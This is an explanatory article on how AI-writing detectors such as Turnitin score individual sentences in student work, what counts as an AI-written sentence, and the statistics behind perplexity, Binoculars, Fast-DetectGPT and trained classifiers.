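# Sentence-level AI-detection scores and their use in reviewing student work

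## What an AI-writing report is and where it enters a plagiarism review

An AI-writing detector is a program that estimates whether a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, wrote a text. Universities and schools run detectors on student work, often inside the software that already checks it for copying. The detector produces an AI-writing report, which contains a copy of the submission with some sentences marked and a single number or label for the whole submission, called the document figure. The marks are based on sentence scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher for sentences that more closely resemble machine writing. The reviewer, a teacher or an academic integrity officer, reads the report and decides what to do.

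Turnitin, which built its business on matching student papers against existing text, released its AI-writing detector in April 2023. The AI-writing report opens from the same screen as the older similarity report, which shows matching text. The two reports look alike and both give a percentage, but they are based on different kinds of evidence.

### How a detector tells machine text from human text

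A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, based on the words so far. After "The committee postponed its", a model might give "decision" 40%, "meeting" 25% and "vote" 15%, and spread the remaining 20% over the rest of its vocabulary. It writes by picking a word, usually one of the likelier ones, adding it to the text and computing new probabilities. Turnitin explains detection by saying that models consistently choose probable words, while people write in inconsistent and idiosyncratic ways, so a student's next word is often one a model would have ranked low.

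Detectors commonly use a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into classes from examples with known answers. Turnitin trains its classifier on human-written academic papers and AI-generated text. The classifier learns statistical patterns from these examples, and Turnitin's engineers do not program it to measure predictability or any other named quality. Turnitin concedes that individual predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms", so a reviewer may be unable to find out why one sentence is marked and the next is not.

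The classifier gives each sentence a score, and the maker of the detector chooses a threshold. The detector labels sentences that score above the threshold "AI" and the rest "human". Wherever the threshold is set, the detector will make two kinds of error. A false positive is human writing labeled as AI, and a miss is AI writing labeled as human. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

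Two rates measure these errors. The false positive rate is the share of human-written items that the detector wrongly flags, and recall is the share of AI-written items that it correctly flags. The University of Melbourne explains both rates to its staff in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, using figures that Turnitin published in August 2023. The detector has gone through several versions since then. A document counted as flagged if its AI-writing figure was above 20%. The detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers from before 2019, which Turnitin assumed were human work (the false positive rate). It correctly flagged 84.2% of about 7,000 documents containing AI text (recall) and missed about 16%.

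Turnitin says it aims to keep the false positive rate for whole documents under 1% and accepts missing more AI writing in return. It says a document reported as 50% AI writing could contain as much as 65%.

### One essay from upload to report

In this invented example, a first-year student writes an essay on why Victorian London built its sewers. The essay has a title, three headings, 40 sentences of prose, a bulleted list of dates, a table of cholera deaths and a list of references. The student uploads it to the course page as a .docx file.

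Turnitin first checks whether it can process the file at all. As Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* sets out, the submission must meet these requirements:

- The file is a .docx, .pdf, .txt or .rtf, and smaller than 100 MB.
- It contains at least 300 words of continuous prose and no more than 30,000 words.
- The language is English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Turkish, Dutch or German.

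A file that fails gets no percentage. Next the software removes whatever it predicts is not a sentence, such as headers, lists, references, data tables, formulas and code. The sewer essay loses its title, headings, dates, table and references, which leaves its 40 prose sentences. Only words in the remaining sentences count towards the 300-word minimum, so a 900-word lab report made up largely of tables and bullet points can fall short. Turnitin has, however, processed prose inside tables since August 2023, according to the release notes in its *AI writing detection model*. Turnitin warns that the detector does not reliably detect AI text in poetry, scripts or annotated bibliographies.

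The detector then scores each remaining sentence, taking the surrounding text into account. It labels sentences that score above a threshold as AI and highlights them in blue. The document figure is the percentage of evaluated sentences labeled as AI. Turnitin gives no value for what it calls "a determined threshold", so the invented essay uses 0.5.

| Sentences | Part of the essay | Scores | Highlighted |
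|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Opening | 0.62 and 0.41 | Sentence 1 |
| 3–14 | Background, with two quotations | 0.03 to 0.38 | None |
| 15–25 | How the sewers worked | 0.71 to 0.97 | All eleven |
| 26–38 | Argument from the course reading | 0.05 to 0.44, except sentence 31 at 0.55 | Sentence 31 |
| 39–40 | Conclusion | 0.47 and 0.58 | Sentence 40 |

Fourteen of the 40 sentences score above 0.5, so the document figure is 35%. A threshold of 0.7 would remove the three isolated highlights but keep the block of eleven, lowering the figure to 27.5% for the same essay.

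When the detector labels 1% to 19% of the text as AI, Turnitin shows an asterisk with no number or highlights, because its tests found more false positives in that range. If the detector had marked only sentences 1, 31 and 40, the share would have been 7.5%, and the reviewer would have seen only the asterisk.

The reviewer opens the report from the AI Writing tab, as Turnitin's *How to access the AI Writing Report* describes, and sees the 35% and the sentences highlighted in blue. Turnitin's guides describe a percentage and highlighted text but don't mention a score for each sentence. Going by those guides, sentence 31 at 0.55 would look the same as a sentence at 0.97. The student sees the percentage and highlights only if the instructor downloads the report as a PDF and shares it.

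An essay's score can also depend on the date of the report. Turnitin changed the architecture of its English detector in October 2026 to place the boundaries between human and AI passages more accurately, and it does not rescore old submissions unless someone resubmits them.

University guides often lag behind these changes. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide, last updated in March 2026, still gives a limit of 15,000 words, although Turnitin doubled it to 30,000 in July 2024. The guide also explains a second highlight colour, which marked AI text reworked by a paraphrasing tool until Turnitin dropped the colour in August 2026. Turnitin's own *File requirements for an AI writing report* still lists three languages instead of seven.

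### The similarity report next to it

Suppose the sewer essay also has a similarity score of 12%, meaning that 12% of its words match text in Turnitin's database. The database holds web pages, journals and other publications, and previously submitted student papers. Each match in the essay has a number that leads to a card with the source's name and, for a web page, its full address.

A reviewer can check such a match directly. If a sentence about the Great Stink of 1858 matches a museum's web page, the reviewer and the student can both open the page and compare the two texts. They won't dispute that the match exists, but they may disagree about what it means, since quotations and reference lists also produce matches, and a high score can come entirely from properly cited material. For this reason, Turnitin says that it checks only for matching text, not for plagiarism, and that a person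 must always review the result.

Unlike a text match, the AI score does not come with a source the reviewer can check. If a language model wrote sentences 15 to 25, it generated them for this student, so there is probably no earlier text to find. The reviewer has only a prediction that these sentences resemble machine writing more than human writing, and rereading the report will not confirm it. Similarly, a student who did write sentence 31 cannot disprove the highlight by pointing to the sentence. Drafts and notes might help, but they are evidence from outside the report.

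Turnitin computes the similarity and AI percentages independently. An essay copied by hand from a website can have a high similarity score and no AI highlights, and a chatbot's essay can show the reverse. Similarity is a percentage of all the words in the document, while the AI figure is a percentage of the sentences left after filtering, so adding the sewer essay's 12% and 35% would be meaningless.

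### Why detectors score sentences

From the 35% figure alone, the reviewer of the sewer essay would not know which passages to check. An essay could get that score if it had one machine-written block in the middle, if it had a suspect sentence in every paragraph, or if its author wrote all of it in a stiff, formulaic style. The reviewer would need to ask the student different questions in each case.

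When GPTZero, another detector maker, launched a version for educators in early 2023, it added highlighting of the portions most likely to be AI-generated, which it called a key feature that educators had been requesting. The research paper *Beyond Black Box AI-Generated Plagiarism Detection* (2023) argued that human evaluators could not interpret the verdicts of existing tools, and proposed giving evaluators a probability for each sentence as well as for the document.

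Another reason is technical. Many student texts mix sentences written by a person with sentences written by a language model. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *SenFlow* that detectors built to judge whole documents assume a single author and cannot handle such texts. If the student wrote 29 sentences of the sewer essay and a chatbot wrote 11, labeling the whole essay either "AI" or "human" would be wrong.

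Sentence-level scores are less accurate than whole-answer scores because a single sentence contains few clues to its author. *Beyond Black Box AI-Generated Plagiarism Detection* describes a method that measures how closely each sentence of a student's answer resembles ChatGPT's answers to the same question. The method classified 80% of sentence comparisons correctly, compared with 94% for whole answers. One human-written sentence in the paper, on hackers' "deep and complete understanding" of their subject, was closer to a ChatGPT sentence than ChatGPT's own sentences were to each other on average. Averaging over a whole answer reduces the effect of such chance resemblances.

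This may be why the University of Melbourne advises staff to use Turnitin's detector on an entire piece of work and not to rely on its judgements of individual sentences. That advice is hard to reconcile with a report made of highlighted sentences. A reasonable compromise is to use the highlights to choose which passages to examine, and to look elsewhere for evidence of who wrote them.

### What the reviewer does with the report

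Turnitin leaves the decision to the institution. Its *How should I review the AI Writing report?* describes the figure as "a single data point" for educators to weigh against what they know of the student and the work. Elsewhere, Turnitin states that the figure should not be the sole basis for adverse action against a student.

Melbourne turns this into a rule. A high AI figure alone is not grounds for an allegation of misconduct, and staff must first find evidence from other sources. Its list of what to look for includes:

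- references or facts that turn out to be false
- a marked difference in language or knowledge from the student's earlier work
- language that is not typical of the subject or the level of the course
- shifts of style within the submission
- leftover chatbot text, such as the words "regenerate text"
- unusual contents in the file's metadata

For the sewer essay, the reviewer could start with sentences 15 to 25, check any sources they cite and compare the passage with the student's last assignment. Sentences 1 and 40 deserve more caution because Turnitin found, soon after the launch, that false positives were more common in the first and last few sentences of a document, where students often write generic introductions and conclusions. Turnitin changed the detector in May 2023 to reduce these false positives.

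Staff usually talk with the student before taking any formal step. The University of Wisconsin-Superior's *Canvas* guide suggests that the instructor show the student Turnitin's analysis and ask how the work came about. The student may have a change history from a word processor, or may discover that their writing software has AI functions they did not know about. Melbourne also lets staff talk with the student, ask for drafts and notes, or test the student's understanding of the topic, but they must not make an allegation at this stage.

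Many cases can end there. An instructor at UW-Superior does not have to act on the figure, or use the detector at all. If doubts remain, the instructor can open the university's misconduct process, where the standard of proof determines how much the report can count. Meanwhile, the instructor marks the submission "Under Review" in the gradebook so the student knows the grade may change.

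## What counts as an AI-written sentence

A sentence score estimates a label that the detector learned from its training examples, so reviewers can't interpret the score without knowing what the developers counted as AI-written.

Any sensible rule would classify a sentence that a chatbot wrote from scratch as AI-written and one that a student typed without help as human-written. Much writing falls between these cases. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked the chatbot to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text they supplied.

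### Wording, ideas, degree of change and permission

Someone who asks whether a sentence is AI-written may have any of four questions in mind:

- Who produced the wording?
- Who produced the ideas?
- How far did a tool change the wording?
- Did the rules of the course allow it?

Suppose the student drafts this sentence for the sewer essay: "In 1858 the smell of the Thames was so bad that MPs finally decides to pay for new sewers." A chatbot rewrites it as "The stench of the Thames in 1858 finally compelled Parliament to fund a new sewer system." The chatbot chose most of the words, but the claim is still the student's. Whether the student was allowed to do this depends only on the course rules.

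A detector analyzes only the finished text, without the draft, the chatbot conversation or the course rules, so its score is evidence about the wording.

A whole text, however, can carry some trace of who planned it. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a text's creator, who sets out its content and logic, from its editor, who controls the phrasing. They split texts into clauses and counted the relations between them, such as cause, contrast and elaboration. Human texts had more clauses that attribute a statement to someone or place events in time, and machine texts had more elaboration and cause. These profiles largely survived editing. On a scale where 1 means an identical profile, human texts scored 0.92 against their AI-polished versions and 0.84 against AI-generated ones.

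Li and colleagues used this pattern to build a detector that sorts texts into four classes: human, AI-polished human, AI-generated, and AI-generated but "humanized" to hide its origin. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught about 83% of the texts in each class on average. The method needs many clauses, so it is little help with a single sentence. It also detects how a text is organized rather than who had the ideas, so it might miss a student who took a thesis from a chatbot but built the argument alone.

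### Six hard cases

The label becomes difficult when the wording and the ideas have different sources, or when a sentence has passed through several hands.

| Case | Source of the wording | Source of the ideas | Label from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model corrects the grammar of a student's sentence | Student, apart from a word or two | Student | Human |
| A model polishes a student's sentence | Mostly the model | Student | Disputed |
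| A model translates a student's sentence into English | Model | Student | AI |
| A student reworks a model's sentence | Both | Model, perhaps with additions | Disputed |
| A student writes from a model's outline | Student | Largely the model | Human |
| A student quotes a chatbot | Model | Model | AI |

In the sewer sentence, a grammar correction would change "decides" to "decided" and leave the other 18 words unchanged. Few people would call the result AI-written, but it would count as AI-written under a rule that includes any AI involvement.

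If a sentence's label depends on its wording, an essay that a student composes in Polish and a model translates into English counts as AI-written from start to finish. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?*, class both translation and grammar improvement as benign uses, and they criticize detectors that offer only the labels "human" and "machine".

No set number of replaced words makes a chatbot's sentence the student's own. A student who writes their own sentences from a chatbot's outline should get low AI-detection scores. Those scores would be accurate about the wording, but they would not help a reviewer determine whether the ideas were borrowed.

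If an essay about chatbots openly quotes one, a detector may correctly highlight the quotation as AI-written, but that highlight has no bearing on misconduct. Turnitin does not list quotations among the kinds of text its detector leaves out.

### Any AI rewrite counts: OpAI-Bench

Researchers who test detectors must decide these cases, because they need a correct answer to compare each score with. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a sentence in their test collection, OpAI-Bench, as AI once they have selected it for a model to rewrite.

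Bsharat and colleagues began with 15,722 human-written student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. Models then edited each text in eight rounds, each starting from the result of the last. The share of sentences selected for editing grew each round, and a selected sentence stayed selected in every later round. The table shows the schedule, with results for student essays using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model, as the detector. The F1 score combines the share of AI sentences found with the share of flags that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

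| Version | Edit in this round | Sentences labeled AI | F1 on student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | Not applicable |
| 1 | Polish | 15% | 22.0 |
| 2 | Paraphrase | 25% | 45.5 |
| 3 | Change of style | 40% | 65.5 |
| 4 | Compress | 50% | 52.7 |
| 5 | Expand | 60% | 69.7 |
| 6 | Change of style | 75% | 81.5 |
| 7 | Paraphrase | 90% | 77.5 |
| 8 | Polish | 100% | 78.0 |

Part of the rise is arithmetic, since a flag is more likely to be correct when more of the sentences are AI-written. That makes the fall at version 4 more striking. Bsharat and colleagues traced the fall partly to the type of edit. When they held the share of AI sentences constant, the general-purpose models were worse at detecting compressed sentences, where the editing model adds few words of its own, than expanded ones.

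By version 8, a model had rewritten every sentence, yet Claude Haiku recognized only 64% of the sentences in essays and 31% of those in government reports as AI. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses the probabilities a language model assigns to words, flagged fewer whole essays as the editing went on, from about 20% at version 1 to 12% at version 8.

Some of these misses are due as much to the labeling rule as to the detectors. In a 40-sentence essay, six sentences go through all eight rounds and the last four selected are polished only once, but all ten get the same label. The rule also labels every word of a selected sentence as AI, including words the student wrote and the model kept. A low score for a lightly polished sentence may fairly reflect its wording, but OpAI-Bench counts it as an error.

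Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed schedule may not match how people write with AI. A student is unlikely to send the same sentence through eight different instructions, and the lightly edited versions are probably closer to ordinary use.

### Moving the boundary: the GEDE essays

Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, let teachers decide where to draw the line between human and AI writing. Their GEDE dataset has more than 900 student essays and over 12,500 essays that models generated or revised, most of them about 300 words long. It sorts them into eight contribution levels, from entirely the student's work to machine text disguised as human writing.

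Gehring and Paaßen measured how well several detectors separated the two sides of each possible boundary. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares Fast-DetectGPT with RoBERTa, a language model that they trained to tell fully human essays from fully generated ones.

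| Level | What the model did | Fast-DetectGPT, if this is the last level counted as human | RoBERTa, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Nothing | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Improve-Human | Corrected minor grammar and language mistakes | 0.891 | 0.768 |
| Rewrite-Human | Rewrote the student's text | 0.901 | 0.711 |
| Summary | Wrote an essay from a summary of the student's text | 0.778 | 0.631 |
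| Task+Summary | Did the same with the task description added | 0.724 | 0.588 |
| Task | Wrote from the task description alone | Always AI | Always AI |
| Rewrite-LLM | Rewrote another model's essay | Always AI | Always AI |
| Humanize | Paraphrased generated text to hide its origin | Always AI | Always AI |

Every row uses the same essays and detectors, and only the definition of "human" changes. RoBERTa looks better than the other detector if a school forbids all AI help, but much worse if the school permits grammar correction. Its AUC falls from 0.938 to 0.768 because it often gives high scores to student essays that a model had changed only slightly.

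Gehring and Paaßen set their boundary after the Rewrite-Human level because they assumed most teachers would accept minor improvements. A teacher who allows proofreading but not rewriting would set it one level earlier. Gehring and Paaßen concluded that the detectors produced too many false positives for use in education, especially on student texts that a model had improved.

GPTZero, which can label a text "mixed", reached an AUC of 0.90 on a sample of 569 texts that included grammar-corrected essays. But in preliminary tests it almost never assigned that label, giving it an average probability of only 0.006.

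GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 generated the essays. Both are old models by late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The summaries were also machine-generated, in place of the notes that students actually give a chatbot. Neither limitation affects the point about boundaries, because the table compares each detector with itself.

### Measuring the degree of editing: EditLens and MixDetect

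Thai and colleagues have a more basic objection to sentence labeling, which they call "ill-posed" when a student and a chatbot have both contributed to every sentence. If the chatbot paraphrases the student's paragraph, for example, the question of whether each sentence is AI-written has no correct answer. A yes-or-no label does work if the student writes one paragraph and the chatbot writes the next, because each sentence has one author.

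The detector EditLens estimates how heavily AI has edited a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. To train it, its developers had models edit human texts according to 303 instructions and measured how far each result had moved from the original. One measure turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between the lists. Changes below a small minimum, such as one added comma, did not count as AI editing. After training, EditLens makes its estimate from the edited text alone.

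Thai and colleagues also asked three people with long exposure to AI text to pick the more heavily edited text in each of 100 pairs. Agreement among the three people and the distance measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The measure matches human judgment moderately well, but people do not fully agree on what heavy editing is.

A score of this kind lets the same detector apply different rules, depending on the threshold. Thai and colleagues set EditLens's threshold at 0.039 to separate human texts from those with any AI involvement, and it classified 93.8% of texts correctly. They raised the threshold to 0.960 to separate fully generated texts from everything else, and it classified 96.4% correctly. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, which sells its own detector, and they tested EditLens mainly on texts made in the same way as its training data.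 Its macro-F1 for telling human, edited and generated texts apart fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, a kind of writing absent from the training data.

EditLens scores can also reflect a student's edits to a chatbot's text. When human experts edited AI-generated answers, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average, though the ideas may still have been the model's.

An EditLens score describes a whole text, so a reviewer can't tell from it which sentences a model changed. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, score individual words instead. They trained their detector, MixDetect, on human texts paired with AI-edited versions, and labeled each word of the edited version in one of three ways:

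- A word that survived from the original counts as unedited.
- A word that replaced another gets an intensity from 0 to 1, which is higher the further its meaning in context has moved.
- A word with no counterpart in the original gets an intensity of 1.

In the polished sewer sentence, "Thames" would count as the student's word and "stench" as a mild replacement for "smell". OpAI-Bench would label both words as AI.

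MixDetect uses these word scores to calculate the scope of the editing, Q (the share of words affected), and its intensity, M (the average size of the change in those words). The overall magnitude is S = Q × M. If a model alters 60 words of a 100-word passage at an intensity of 0.25, S is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If it instead inserts 15 of the 100 words and leaves the rest alone, S is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. The two passages get the same score, although the first has had a general polish and the second may contain a sentence that the student never wrote.

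MixDetect is better at locating edits than at measuring their size. Given one edited and one unedited word, it ranks the edited word higher 88.5% of the time. Its estimates of how much a replacement word differed from the original correlated only weakly with the measured difference (0.384, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Its overall scores agree closely with those of EditLens, but Bao and colleagues trained it on the EditLens data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

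The detector gave 86 essays an average score of 0.011 both before and after people revised them, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. Human revision therefore does not seem to raise the score. After professional writers edited AI-generated texts, the version of MixDetect trained only on human and AI-edited writing gave lower scores to 96.8% of them, but to only 66.5% of the texts in a different expert-edited set.

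Bao and colleagues warn against using MixDetect as the sole basis for a misconduct decision. MixDetect infers an edit from the style of the finished text and never compares the text with a real draft.

### Polished prose does not look like generated prose

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) tests whether AI polishing is a weaker form of AI generation. If it were, a detector trained on fully generated text would easily catch polished text. The study compares about 5,000 human texts, 40,000 generated texts and 273,000 AI-edited texts on 14 measurable features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation.

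Across eight models and five kinds of writing, generated text had higher lexical diversity (a more varied vocabulary) and higher entropy (a more even use of different words) than human text. A simple classifier that used only 14 text features told human from generated texts with about 92% accuracy, although accuracy fell to 79% for the most human-like model.

Editing did not reproduce this pattern. Shan and colleagues compared each edited text with its original and divided the average change by the spread of the changes. On this scale, lexical diversity rose slightly, by 0.24, and entropy fell by 0.28. The largest effect was a drop of 3.10 in lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. Lexical density contributes little to recognizing generated text. The effects also varied by editor, and only one of the three editing models raised entropy.

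A reviewer can measure the drop in lexical density only by comparing a text with its original draft, which is often unavailable. People differ in how densely they write, which probably hides much of the change. Without the originals, the 14-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.80 for telling edited from human texts, compared with 0.98 for telling edited from generated ones. When Shan and colleagues used it to sort texts into all three classes, it misclassified edited text as human far more often than as generated.

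Other methods can still detect polishing. A version of EditLens scored 0.97 at telling edited texts from human ones, though Shan and colleagues had borrowed the EditLens editing instructions, which may have helped it. It scored lower, 0.85, at telling edited texts from generated ones.

For polished student prose, the result depends heavily on the detector. A detector that relies on signs that a model generated the text may miss a paragraph that a chatbot has thoroughly reworded. The RoBERTa detector in the GEDE tests made the opposite mistake, giving high scores to essays with a few corrections. Highlighting therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot composed a sentence, nor does its absence prove that no AI touched it. Shan and colleagues did not test student essays, and their three editing models were all publicly downloadable, so the size of these effects in coursework remains uncertain.

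### Grammar checkers

Students who dispute an AI score often say they used only Grammarly, a writing assistant. Turnitin says its detector does not target Grammarly's corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation. In the company's tests on human-written documents, the detector "in most cases" did not flag changes made with the free or paid version of Grammarly or with other grammar checkers.

Turnitin doesn't report the error rate for these tests, how many documents it tested, or when. Because the assurance covers only "most cases," some students could still be wrongly flagged. It also excludes Grammarly's generative features, including drafting, paraphrasing and summarizing, whose output Turnitin says the detector will probably flag.

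Knowing which product a student used is little help in deciding whether a sentence is AI-written. The University of Notre Dame Australia tells students that they are using generative AI when they have Grammarly rewrite or summarize text, improve its fluency, or change its tone or formality. A student could easily think of improving fluency as a grammar check.

Tests of Grammarly support the distinction. Thai and colleagues applied nine of its ready-made instructions to 197 human-written texts. EditLens gave its lowest scores after "Fix any mistakes" and its highest after "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed". Using MixDetect, Bao and colleagues found that "Fix any mistakes" barely changed the scope or intensity of editing, while "Paraphrase it" caused a relatively large rise in intensity. Neither group ran these texts through Turnitin, so the results show how much the instructions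 alter a text but not what Turnitin would highlight.

Turnitin is inconsistent about what its AI-writing percentage covers. In one place it says the percentage covers text that AI tools may have "generated or modified", which would include a student's sentence that a chatbot polished. Elsewhere it says the percentage covers text that AI probably generated, including text later altered with a paraphrasing or disguising tool, which should exclude the student's polished sentence. Under either description, a highlight on that sentence would not count as a false positive, because Turnitin's false positive rate covers only fully human-written text.

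Individual disputes are hard to learn from because the accounts rarely establish which writing-tool features the student used. In *AI Detection and Grammarly*, a thread on a Turnitin user forum, one instructor describes an assignment that scored 73%, for which the student admitted only to using Grammarly. San José State University's *Exploring a Classroom Scenario* uses a similar dispute over a 64% score for training. Pangram's *A trusted proofreading tool now uses AI to write for students* describes a college student in Georgia who went on academic probation after an AI detector flagged her paper. She said she had only proofread it with the free version of Grammarly, and Grammarly stated that its basic suggestions "are not powered by generative AI".

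After repeated disputes of this kind, the University of Notre Dame in the United States decided that a professor's ban on generative AI also covers editing tools such as Grammarly. Under such a ban, reviewers don't have to work out which feature a student used, but students can't use even the grammar corrections that Turnitin says its detector mostly ignores. Grammarly has since added a feature that records how a student wrote a document, which could provide evidence of editing that isn't visible in the finished text.

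## Scoring a sentence by itself

A detector that has only the finished text can score a sentence by measuring how predictable its words are, by applying a trained classifier, or by comparing it with a chatbot's answers to the same assignment question.

### Word probabilities and perplexity

To measure predictability, a detector runs the sentence through a language model and records the probability the model gives each word based on the words before it. This model can be different from any the student may have used. The table shows the calculation for a six-word sentence from the sewer essay, with invented probabilities. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

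| Word | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| smell | 0.01 | −4.605 |
| forced | 0.05 | −2.996 |
| Parliament | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| to | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| act | 0.30 | −1.204 |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, about 0.00001. That figure is of little use for comparing sentences, because a long sentence nearly always has a lower probability than a short one, whoever wrote it. Detectors therefore average the logarithms:

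mean log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

For this sentence the mean is −11.44 / 6 = −1.91. Perplexity expresses the same information on a different scale:

perplexity = e^(−mean log-probability)

The sentence has a perplexity of e^1.91, or about 6.7, the same as if each word had been one of 6.7 equally likely options. If the model had given every word a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value. A perplexity-based detector treats low values as a sign of machine writing.

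One word can change the result for a short sentence. Suppose the student writes "stench" instead of "smell", the model gives "stench" a probability of 0.0005, and the other probabilities stay the same. The sentence's perplexity then rises from 6.7 to 11.1. In a 400-word essay, the same substitution would raise the essay's perplexity by less than 1%.

### Allowing for an unusual subject

Perplexity also depends on the subject. "London lies on the Thames" is predictable whether a student or a chatbot writes it. Conversely, a chatbot's text can have high perplexity when it follows an odd instruction. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are easy to predict from that request, but a detector has only the answer. Without the request, the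 combination is unexpected, so the perplexity is high and the text passes for human. Hans and colleagues call this the "capybara problem".

Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for it by using two closely related language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity, which is the mean log-probability with the minus sign removed, by a second quantity called the log cross-perplexity:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

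The cross-perplexity measures how poorly one model's predictions match the other's. At each position in the text, the detector multiplies the first model's probability for each word in the vocabulary by the logarithm of the second model's, and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over all positions and removes the minus sign. If the subject makes the next word hard for any model to predict, the perplexity and cross-perplexity both rise, so their ratio stays about the same.

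To use invented figures, the sentence about the smell might have a log-perplexity of 1.91 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.40, for a ratio of 0.80. A chatbot's sentence about the capybara might have values of 3.00 and 3.77. Its perplexity would be about 20, three times that of the first sentence, but its ratio would also be 0.80. If a person wrote about the capybara in less predictable words, with a log-perplexity of 3.77 and the same log cross-perplexity, the ratio would be 1.00.

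Binoculars labels a text as machine-written if the ratio is below 0.901. GPT-4's capybara paragraph scored 0.73, although its perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text. In tests on whole documents, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones. Its detection rate was higher for longer texts.

Hans and colleagues describe the score as a prediction of how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text. Models can generate passages they have memorized, so a student who copies out a famous paragraph may get a machine-like score even though the paragraph predates chatbots.

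### Comparing each word with its alternatives

Fast-DetectGPT, which appeared in the OpAI-Bench and GEDE tests, makes a similar correction with a statistic called conditional probability curvature. The idea comes from *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which showed that machine text tends to sit near a peak in a model's log-probability. Small rewrites therefore usually make machine text less probable, while they can make human text either more or less probable. DetectGPT needed about a hundred rewrites of each passage to measure this difference.

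Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, left the passage as it was and compared each word with the words the model might have chosen in its place. This made detection about 340 times faster. The formula is:

curvature = (L − μ) / σ

L is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words in the text. μ is the average total if the word at each position were instead drawn at random from the model's probabilities, given the text's actual preceding words. σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of those random totals. A high curvature means the text's words were more probable than the model's typical alternatives. In the tests, machine-written passages usually had a curvature of around 3, and human ones were close to 0.

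The top half of the formula combines two older measures, the log-probability of the text and entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about each next word. When the detector used the same model that had generated the text, the average AUC across five models was 0.87 for mean log-probability alone, 0.50 for entropy alone (no better than guessing), and 0.99 for the curvature statistic. Those models were already old at the time, and a detector rarely has access to the model a student used. When the detector used other models instead, the curvature statistic's AUC was 0.96 for passages from ChatGPT and 0.91 for those from GPT-4.

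Curvature also depends on length. Suppose, as a simplified example, that at every position the model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. A writer who picks the likeliest word half the time has an average curvature of 0 at any length. One who picks it three-quarters of the time averages 1 over 4 words, 2 over 16 words and 3 over 36 words. In both cases, individual texts typically differ from the average by about 1. Because the second writer's average curvature rises with length even though their habits stay the same, a threshold that suits whole passages would miss many of their sentences. In tests on stories cut to different lengths, Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate as the passages grew longer.

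A developer who wants a sentence score from 0 to 1 has to convert the Binoculars ratio or the curvature to that scale. The developer can instead choose a threshold for either statistic and label each sentence according to which side it falls on.

### Trained classifiers and the sigmoid

With a trained classifier, developers do not have to decide which statistic separates human from machine text. The classifier converts the text into a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, that represent its features. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results:

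z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The raw output z can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the sigmoid turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw output of 0 becomes a score of 0.5. An output of 0.2 becomes 0.55, the score of sentence 31 in the sewer essay. An output of 3.5 becomes 0.97, the highest score in the block of eleven highlighted sentences. The sigmoid flattens towards the ends, so doubling the raw output from 3.5 to 7 raises the score only from 0.97 to 0.999.

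During training, the classifier scores sentences whose authorship is known, and each score gets a penalty. For an AI-written sentence, the penalty is usually −ln(score), which is 0.03 for a score of 0.97, 0.60 for 0.55 and 3.00 for 0.05. For a human-written sentence, it is −ln(1 − score). The training program adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the total penalty, so scores that are far from the correct answer lead to the strongest corrections.

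If a detector is calibrated, 80% of the sentences it scores 0.8 are AI-written. The sigmoid only ensures that scores fall between 0 and 1, so calibration has to be checked separately.

In a white paper, Turnitin (2024) described its classifier's output as a single number, where 0 means that AI is highly unlikely to have written the text and 1 means that it is "strongly plausible". That version of the classifier scored passages of about five to ten sentences, because that length provides enough words for a reliable prediction.

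Turnitin says its model is "not explicitly programmed" to evaluate perplexity or "burstiness" (variation in features such as sentence length), although popular accounts often explain its scores in those terms. According to the white paper, the company chose a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, because it captures subtler patterns than a few hand-picked measures can.

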